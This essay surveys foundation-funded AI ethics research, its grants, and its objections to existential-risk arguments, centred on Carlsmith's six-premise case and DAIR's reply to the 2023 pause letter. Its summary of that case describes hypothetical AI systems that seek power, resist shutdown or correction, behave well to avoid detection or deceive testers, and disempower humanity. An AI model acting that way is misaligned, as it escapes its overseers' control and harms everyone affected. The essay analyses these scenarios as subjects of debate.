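# Foundation-Funded AI Ethics Research and Its Objections to Existential-Risk Arguments

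## The argument for existential risk from AI and four ways to oppose it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise drastically and permanently damage humanity's future. This includes humans permanently losing control to AI, even if they survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential case for taking the risk seriously in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and in 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about it. Other researchers reject the idea or object to the attention it receives. Many of them study present harms, meaning harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of work. Since 2017 the Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar foundations and their partners have funded such research, and several authors at organisations they support have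 attacked existential-risk arguments in print.

The dispute is largely between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which both took shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI safety researchers work largely on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also describes a heavy influence from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do good and is a major source of money for work on existential risk. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and transparency in deployed systems, and they ask whose values a system serves. The two communities also have different funders. In *We're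 Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. On the ethics side, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, pledged $500 million over five years, as the MacArthur Foundation announced in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

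AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely write together. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within one field. But by their keyword count, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at major conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213.

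Critics often target artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists several rival definitions and rejects them, in part on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Critics also often target longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority. Longtermists have a strong reason to rank existential risk above most other problems, but a person can worry about losing control of AI within the lifetime of people now living without caring more than others do about the far future.

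### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lays the argument out in steps that a critic can dispute one at a time. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, according to the page *Joe Carlsmith* from the research organisation Forethought. He later recalled that one of his team's aims was to let a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff read their views on AI and either be persuaded or point out the mistake.

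His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, and does not use the term AGI. These systems have three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans toward objectives using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent with reasonable accuracy what they would gain from power over people and their surroundings.

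Each premise in the argument below assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070. The short names are Carlsmith's.

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
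4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

The middle steps of the argument rest on the claim that power helps with almost any goal. A system cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, and more money or computing power would help with most tasks. Bostrom and others use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A system whose objective differs from what its developers wanted therefore has a reason to resist correction.

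Carlsmith gives reasons for and against each step. He expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for much of the work that people want from AI, but he sees a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do that work instead. On alignment, he notes that developers train current systems by searching for one that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives it ends up with. But he also notes that a system need only behave acceptably in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many faults unless the system was actively deceiving its testers.

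A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it is still far from the disempowerment of everyone. People tend to respond to disasters. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and Carlsmith imagines that AI accidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international bans. He also says this response could fail if AI improves too quickly, if cautious developers lose ground to reckless ones, or if misaligned systems behave well for years because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk of detection.

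Even the last premise is open to dispute, because the loss would be smaller if an AI system that took control created a good future. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone leads to good values, and gives the premise a 95% probability.

### What the numbers are for

His original estimates multiply out like this:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The first two figures give a 52% chance that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. Factoring in alignment difficulty reduces this to about 21%, high-impact failures to 13.5%, and disempowerment to 5.4%. The final step reduces it to roughly 5%.

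Carlsmith rightly asks readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. By November 2025, when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That figure has no 2070 deadline, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier two.

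A second set of estimates shows disagreement over the premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people it selects for their record of accurate prediction. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
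|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the chain, that people would build such systems and struggle to align them. They disagreed with him about what would happen next, especially about whether the damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Their figure for all six premises is a direct estimate. Multiplying their six medians gives only about 0.2%, which suggests how unstable such estimates are. Carlsmith did not move his own estimates far toward theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he regards the catastrophe premise as largely a question of ethics.

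*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's report treats safety as the default and catastrophe as the outcome that needs a long list of conditions, which may bias readers toward low estimates. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since one could happen even if some of his premises are false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. His argument also leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen. Refuting one premise therefore defeats his argument and lowers the estimate of overall risk, but not to zero.

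For sorting objections, the exact values matter less than whether an objection changes any of them. If a critic convinces a reader that the probability assigned to alignment difficulty should be 10% instead of 40%, the total drops from about 5% to about 1.3%. The total stays at about 5% if the critic instead convinces the reader that victims of biased software have a better claim on public money, that AI companies profit from talk of extinction, and that the people who first raised the alarm had disreputable motives.

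### Four kinds of objection

Open conflict between the two communities is rarer in research papers than public debate might suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate 3,555 papers from both fields on how far each engaged with the other field, and checked a sample by hand. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", meaning an effort to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to fall into that group. The scale measures how directly a paper confronts the other field but does not separate the grounds for the attack. Their examples of confrontation include the argument that fears of losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and the argument that a focus on future threats obscures present harm. Only the first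 argument bears on whether the catastrophe will happen.

A premise objection is a reason to think that a step of the risk argument is false or less likely than its defenders claim. One example is the claim that companies will rely on many narrow tools because a single planning agent will not do the work any better.

A priority objection is that other problems deserve the attention and money, whether or not the risk argument is sound. Someone might say, "People who lose their benefits because of faulty software today should come first, however likely a later catastrophe is."

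Political objections are about the effects of making the argument, such as serving companies or concentrating power. One is that talk of extinction helps the largest AI firms persuade governments to let them write the rules.

A critic making an origins objection tries to discredit the argument by pointing to the ideology or motives it came from, as in "Rich men who like science fiction invented this danger, so nobody should believe in it."

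Critics freely combine these objections. In a 2024 newspaper interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and then that the subject draws attention away from more important things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the two remarks together. The first is a premise objection, because it disputes the claim that alignment is difficult. The second is a priority objection, which would stand even if the first were wrong.

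Political facts can change the probability estimates, though not always in the critic's favour. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, argued that doomsday talk intensifies a race between nations to develop AI. If that is right, such talk strengthens the incentives premise and makes catastrophe more likely. The argument's origins can also matter, because most people cannot work through the premises themselves and rely on the judgment of those who have. Carlsmith concedes that the people he discusses AI with are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it, and expects this to distort his thinking. That is a good reason to give his 5% estimate less weight as expert testimony. But it does not identify a faulty premise, and inferring from it that there must be one would be the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a belief by its source.

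### When a critic engages a premise

To engage a premise, a critic has to state it in a form its defenders would accept, then give a reason against it. Both conditions apply to every critic, whoever funds the work.

Carlsmith says explicitly that his argument does not need machines to hate humanity. People might simply be competing with a system for resources, or threatening to shut it down. A writer who mocks the idea that machines will come to hate us therefore does not meet the condition of stating the argument fairly. A critic may also be right that the term "AGI" is too vague to forecast without answering the timelines premise, which depends on the narrower idea of an APS system. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only 40% for AGI, though Carlsmith wonders whether the two definitions justify so wide a gap.

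A single sentence or a bad argument can satisfy the condition on reasons. For example, someone who disputes the timelines premise by listing the failures of older AI systems has engaged the premise, but their evidence may be outdated. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they previously did, in some cases within the next few years.

The test does not rank objections by merit. A political objection can be correct without challenging the premises of the argument for existential risk, because companies can exploit a true warning as easily as a false one. Swoboda and colleagues restate the popular complaint that existential risk is a distraction as a formal argument. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The formal argument's premises are about the consequences of discussing existential risk: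 it brings more hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant voice in policy, and turns companies' and politicians' attention toward the future. None of these premises rules out the danger, so a reader could accept them all and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

Priority objections can be sound for similar reasons. A foundation might accept Carlsmith's figure and still spend its money on present harms because nobody has shown it how to lower that figure, because other funders already support that work, or because it thinks people suffering an injustice now have a claim that the probability of a future catastrophe does not outweigh. These are serious positions, and none requires an opinion about APS systems. The stronger view that existential risk deserves no attention at all is harder to defend. The people harmed by AI today would be among those whom a catastrophe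 disempowered, and a 5% chance of that is not small. An author who dismisses the risk outright is usually assuming that the true figure is close to zero, which needs a premise objection to support it.

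## The foundations, their grants and what they said about extreme risks

Technology fortunes supplied most of the first large fund for AI ethics. In January 2017, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each put $10 million into a new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each, bringing the total to $27 million. The Ford Foundation, which works mainly on inequality and has a $16 billion endowment, did not contribute, and neither did the MacArthur Foundation.

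The fund was meant to bring social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and others into decisions that engineers and companies were making alone. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists news feeds, loans and jobs among the things algorithms already influenced. Its closest statement to a worry about losing control comes from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who feared that AI "decouples big decisions from human understanding and accountability". His concern is about people handing over decisions and does not depend on machines seeking power.

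In July 2017 the fund made its first grants, worth $7.6 million, to nine organisations. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center received $5.9 million for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The other seven shared $1.7 million. According to Omidyar Network (2017), they included two New York research institutes, AI Now and Data & Society. AI Now was to study bias, data collection and healthcare, and Data & Society the human labour hidden in supposedly intelligent systems. The founders expected more donors to join, but the fund does not seem to have grown much. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports that the MIT and Harvard initiative received $26 million between 2017 and 2022.

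### Two institutes that gave up corporate money

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft's research laboratory in New York, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded AI Now at New York University in 2017. Its early donors included Microsoft Research and the AI laboratory DeepMind, as well as MacArthur and the 2017 fund, according to InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, is unsympathetic to AI Now and misdates the institute's founding by ten years, but its donor list is based on AI Now's own funding page.

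The AI Now Institute became independent in mid-2022 and says it has since accepted no corporate donations, including from the technology industry it aims to hold accountable. By June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch, its donors were the Ford and Mozilla foundations, Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network and Luminate, another of Pierre Omidyar's organisations.

Data & Society moved in the same direction more gradually. It lists only Microsoft and Microsoft Research as donors for 2013. Ford and MacArthur first appear in 2014, and their grants cover every year from then through at least 2025. Microsoft last appears in 2017. At both institutes, foundation money partly replaced money from the companies they studied.

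### The founding of DAIR

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as an independent institute on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. Google managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said the company then fired her, but Google said she had resigned. She told *Wired* that she wanted a model for "an independent institution with a different set of incentive structures".

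DAIR started with $3.7 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) names five donors: the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, which works on racial equity in technology. Ford and MacArthur each gave $1 million, together more than half the total. Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) puts the foundation's share at nearly $200,000. If all three grants count toward the $3.7 million, Kapor and Open Society together gave about $1.5 million.

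The donors explained their support in terms of present harms. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), Ford's president, Darren Walker, warned that irresponsible technology worsens bias and discrimination "with shocking speed and effect". MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, called for research "free from corporate constraints" that draws on people the AI field has excluded. Neither mentioned extreme risks. Gebru came closer, saying that people had raised AI to "a superhuman level" and had come to believe it was "both inevitable and beyond our control". She was objecting, a year before ChatGPT, to how people talk about AI, and she gave this as a reason to study the technology alongside the communities it affects.

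The same foundations supported other critics of deployed systems. The Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased facial recognition and similar systems, received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. (Ford, MacArthur and Open Society also help to pay for the *Chronicle*, as it discloses.)

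### The $200 million of 2023

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris and ten foundations announced that the foundations were contributing more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The ten were Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Open Society, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and Wallace Global Fund.

It is unclear what the $200 million includes. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) does not list the recipients or give each donor's share or an end date. It describes the projects it mentions as examples of "ongoing work" that "builds on years of investment", and the foundations mainly promised to align their grants and coordinate future ones. Much of the $200 million was therefore probably money they were already spending or had planned to spend.

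One grant supports this reading. In December 2023 Omidyar Network announced $30 million for work on generative AI, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called the first of the coalition's money "out the door". Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for flaws, was among the first recipients. But Omidyar Network's grant list shows that its $200,000 grant was approved on 23 October, nine days before the coalition went public. Other grants came later, such as $250,000 in December for a training and research body of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

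In May 2024, Omidyar Network, the Kapor Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation promised $25 million to groups working on equity in AI. The San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024) presents the commitment as a response to an order by California's governor to study generative AI. Adding all of these announcements together would count some money twice, because Omidyar described its $30 million as part of the ten-foundation effort. The $25 million may overlap with that effort too.

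### Humanity AI and its first grants

Humanity AI, the $500 million initiative from October 2025, is the largest of these commitments. Six of its ten founding partners (Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Packard, Kapor and Mozilla) had also been in the 2023 coalition. Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel replaced the coalition's other four members. Spread evenly over five years, the money would come to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025.

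Most of the early money from the $500 million has come as "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes from its own budget in areas the partners have agreed on. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors also manages a smaller pooled fund for the group. The agreed areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A project on losing control of AI would fit most naturally under security, but the MacArthur Foundation's examples at the launch were driverless cars and automated credit decisions.

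The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants in February 2026. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. MacArthur calls these grants "representative", but they add up to the whole $10 million. AI Now's grant was to expand its work on national security and AI.

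The pooled fund made its first grants on 12 May 2026. The total in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million for a competition that had not yet opened. The other $8 million went to recipients in ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million.

The ten organisations were:

- AI Now
- DAIR
- the Center for Democracy and Technology
- the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice
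- the Council on Foreign Relations
- Kinfolk Tech
- Partnership on AI
- the Pulitzer Center
- Student Defense
- TechEquity

The $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use and govern AI. Ford counts twelve recipients, presumably because it includes both Data & Society and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) does not give the number of recipients.

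Several of these organisations have little to do with the dispute over existential risk. Student Defense is to help schools adopt AI responsibly, and Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to explore how people remember. Partnership on AI includes companies as well as their critics. A foundation whose main aim was to discredit warnings of extinction would be unlikely to have chosen these ten organisations, although two of them, AI Now and DAIR, include authors who have attacked such warnings.

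Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, lasting up to three years, for projects in education, labour and culture, but not in the initiative's two other areas, security and democracy. People affected by AI, such as workers who want to challenge surveillance by their employer, must lead the projects. The rules exclude proposals that consist only of research, so a stand-alone paper on either side of the existential-risk debate could not win. The competition opened on 10 September 2026 and closed on 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). By early December Humanity AI had not publicly named any winners.

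### General support and earmarked grants

A donor can give a nonprofit general support, also called core or flexible support, which the nonprofit may spend on anything its work requires, including salaries and rent. A donor can also earmark a grant for a particular project or subject. This difference limits what anyone can infer from a grant about a particular publication.

The MacArthur and Ford foundations, DAIR's two largest known donors, have given it general support every time. MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* covers the years when DAIR was a project of that charity, and states that DAIR could use its first grant "across all aspects of its operations". MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records another unrestricted grant in 2025. The Ford Foundation titled both its first grant and its 2023 renewal *Core support to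 the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, and titled the next grant *General Support*.

AI Now's grants are more mixed. Ford's 2019 grant, *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*, let the institute decide how to use the money within that program. Ford's November 2025 grant is called *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, but it is for work on a particular subject, technology companies' unaccountable power.

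| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $250,000 | Core support, policy research program |
| 2021 | MacArthur Foundation | DAIR | $1,000,000 | Flexible support |
| October 2021 | Ford Foundation | DAIR | $1,000,000 | Core support |
| March 2022 | Rockefeller Foundation | DAIR | nearly $200,000 | Documenting harms to marginalised groups |
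| 2023 | MacArthur Foundation | DAIR | $450,000 | Flexible support |
| June 2023 | Omidyar Network | AI Now | $100,000 | No terms listed |
| August 2023 | Ford Foundation | DAIR | $1,100,000 | Core support |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | DAIR | $800,000 | General operating support |
| April 2025 | Ford Foundation | DAIR | $1,250,000 | General support |
| November 2025 | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $367,500 | General support, research on concentrated power |
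| February 2026 | MacArthur Foundation | AI Now | $2,000,000 | National security work |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI | AI Now | $500,000 | Policy research on labour, climate and government |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI | DAIR | $500,000 | Connecting community-driven researchers |

The grants in this table total about $6.3 million for DAIR, including $5.6 million directly from Ford and MacArthur, and about $3.2 million for AI Now. Neither total is a full budget, since both institutes have had other donors, and the size of AI Now's grant from the 2017 fund is unknown.

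Under AI Now's published policy, its funding is "in general" not earmarked for specific projects, and no donor may dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. MacArthur's $2 million for national security, by far the largest grant to AI Now in the table, looks like an exception to the policy on earmarking. But MacArthur described it as money to expand work that the institute was already doing, so the foundation did not necessarily choose the subject, let alone the conclusions.

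General support protects a recipient's independence and makes the money harder to trace. Ford helped pay for DAIR, the institute where the authors worked, so its money supported their papers at least indirectly. The grant records don't show that Ford commissioned any particular paper, and they cannot establish whether the money changed what the authors wrote.

### What the funders said

In these announcements, no officer of Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar says whether existential risk from AI is real. The most direct reference came from Michele Lawrence Jawando, then a senior vice president at Omidyar Network and later its president. In November 2023 she wrote that policymakers and foundations should help steer AI "away from both current and extreme harms". She did not say what counted as extreme. The joint statement that followed mentions threats to national and international security, but most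 of its examples concern bias, disinformation, workers' rights and monopoly.

A month later, Axios reported that the purpose of Omidyar Network's $30 million was "to prioritize immediate AI risks over existential AI risks". This would be a clear priority objection if Omidyar had said it, but the wording is the reporter's. In the surviving quotations from Omidyar's announcement, chief executive Mike Kubzansky talks about responsible technology and safe adoption, and Omidyar Network says one aim of the wider coalition is to improve "the long-term effects of the technology on society".

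Axios also reported that Omidyar had commissioned focus groups from the consultancy FGS Global to help choose its projects. The participants said that racial bias, deepfakes and the protection of intellectual property should come before existential risk. A foundation has good reason to ask people what worries them before it spends money, but their answers don't show whether highly capable AI systems will be hard to align.

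Ford's officers have been less specific. Lori McGlinchey, who directs its technology program, said in May 2026 that fundamental rights should be part of the design and governance of technology, and that people were demanding "greater agency". Palfrey said at the launch of Humanity AI that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with both statements.

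The funders most often say that AI's direction is still open. MacArthur wants Humanity AI to persuade the public and policymakers that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable". Jawando said at the launch that "AI is not destiny, it is design". Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* makes the same point about technology that people "design, deploy, and govern together". DAIR already described itself in March 2022 as rooted in the belief that AI is not inevitable.

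This contradicts none of Carlsmith's premises, though it could sound like a denial of the risk argument. A person can accept his incentives premise and still believe that laws or public pressure could stop people from building such systems. People who campaign for a pause in AI development have to believe something similar, since their campaign would be pointless if the systems were inevitable. If the foundations' grantees did slow the race to build these systems, they might make an existential catastrophe less likely, whatever they think of that risk.

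### Money for people worried about extreme risks

The two groups of donors are not completely separate. In its 2023 survey of AI philanthropy, The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, alongside Ford and MacArthur as donors sceptical of AI. It also reported that Open Philanthropy was the majority funder of the Center for AI Safety, which had recently warned of a "risk of extinction". The records above include no comparable grants from Ford or MacArthur.

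The Packard Foundation, which belonged to the 2023 coalition and helped to found Humanity AI, also backed a new fund in October 2023 for research on the safety of the most capable models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from donors that included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent supporter of work on existential risk. In the joint announcement that OpenAI published, the companies said the money would help society test and evaluate the most capable AI systems. It is not clear how much Packard gave.

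Omidyar Network also funded organizations whose work goes beyond present harms. Its grant list for late 2023 includes $250,000 for EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open language models and does some alignment research, and $150,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology, which studies threats to national and international security. The list doesn't include a purpose for either grant, so they are weak evidence that Omidyar wanted to reduce extreme risks. They do suggest that it was willing to deal with people who work on those risks.

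In early 2024 Omidyar, Ford and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought small stakes in Anthropic, a company whose leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic. The Milken Institute's *Mike Kubzansky* credits Kubzansky with leading the group of investors. They paid a combined $7.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha, a news site in which Ford is also an investor. Kubzansky said the investors mainly wanted workers to "have a seat at the table" when their employers bring in AI, a reason unrelated to extinction. AI Now accepts no money from technology companies, but two of its donors now owned part of Anthropic.

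## The reply to the 2023 pause letter and the claim that extinction talk distracts

In March 2023 an open letter drew DAIR, one of the foundations' grantees, into the argument over existential risk. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter.

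The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered every major developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

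The pause letter asked both whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It did not use the word "extinction". That word reached the headlines two months later, when more than 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023).

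The institute cited twelve works in a footnote to the letter's opening sentence as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. They included Carlsmith's report and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper Google had asked Gebru to retract. That paper is about the biases, environmental costs and other harms of large language models. Its listed authors were Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google with Gebru and now worked at the AI company Hugging Face. The four published a reply to the letter through DAIR on 31 March.

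### The statement from DAIR

The four authors agreed with part of the letter, including its support for watermarking, which they said they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint at length.

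The word "imagined" is the closest they came to objecting to a premise. It was a defensible description of GPT-4, but the letter and Carlsmith's timelines premise are both about systems that nobody had trained yet. Calling such systems imaginary in 2023 gives no reason to think they will stay that way. The 2021 paper's argument that language models produce text without understanding it could have supplied a reason, but they used the paper mainly to criticise how people talk about AI. They warned that inflated, humanlike descriptions deceive people into thinking that "there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". That objection is political, since it concerns the language's effect on its audience. Accepting it would not weaken Carlsmith's argument, because an APS system need not be sentient.

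The authors next objected to the letter's origins. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they tied the institute to longtermism, which they saw as favouring hypothetical people of the far future over people alive today. Longtermism may explain some of the institute's priorities, but nothing in the letter depends on claims about the far future.

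Most of the statement consists of priority objections. The DAIR authors named three harms that deserved the concern: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. These proposals are about governing companies, not about catastrophe, and they overlap with the institute's demands for auditing and liability. The two sides differed more over the pause itself, because the institute wanted to limit how capable new systems could become, while the DAIR authors wanted to change how companies behave at any level of capability.

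They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build. They wrote that the race toward larger systems was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This is a political objection to the letter's framing, but it supports Carlsmith's premise about incentives, since profit is a strong reason to build powerful systems.

Margaret Mitchell added two objections in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Her political objection was that the letter's priorities and narrative benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Her priority objection was that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which was a fair criticism of the drafting but has no bearing on the risk. The institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*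 (2023) that training computation is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above a set threshold.

The institute replied that it was concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and said it had supported measures against them, including the European Union's AI Act. In response to the charge of hype, it said it assumed that AGI was possible and coming sooner than many had expected, but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

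Tegmark's defence of the footnote was weaker. He told Reuters that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence citing them. But that sentence attributes "human-competitive intelligence" to AI systems, a phrase the DAIR authors had singled out as hype.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work also appears in the footnote, objected instead to the letter's focus on very capable systems. She had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She was describing another route to catastrophe, which requires none of Carlsmith's premises about APS systems.

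### Distraction as an argument

The DAIR authors wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with visions of utopia or apocalypse. Others soon took up the charge. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now complained in June 2023 that a ghost story was hijacking attention from what regulation needed to solve, and Joy Buolamwini later made a similar point about money and legislators' attention. *AI and the falling sky* makes the academic case, arguing that headlines about existential risk divert attention from the fair distribution of AI's benefits and harms. Written out, the argument has three steps:

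1. People and institutions have limited attention, time and money.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of these away from present harms.
3. Present harms therefore last longer or get worse, so the talk does damage.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* bases its case on the limits in step 1, which hardly anyone disputes. But those limits don't establish that extinction talk diverts attention from other AI harms. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about football and keep the one about biased hiring software. It may even run more stories about biased software because readers have become interested in AI. Whether extinction talk diverts attention is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between newspapers, parliaments and foundations.

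The last step also depends on the size of the risk. Any attention that extinction talk takes from present harms is a loss if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, but some diversion may be justified if the chance is 5%. The distraction argument therefore combines a priority objection with a factual claim about attention.

### Public attention

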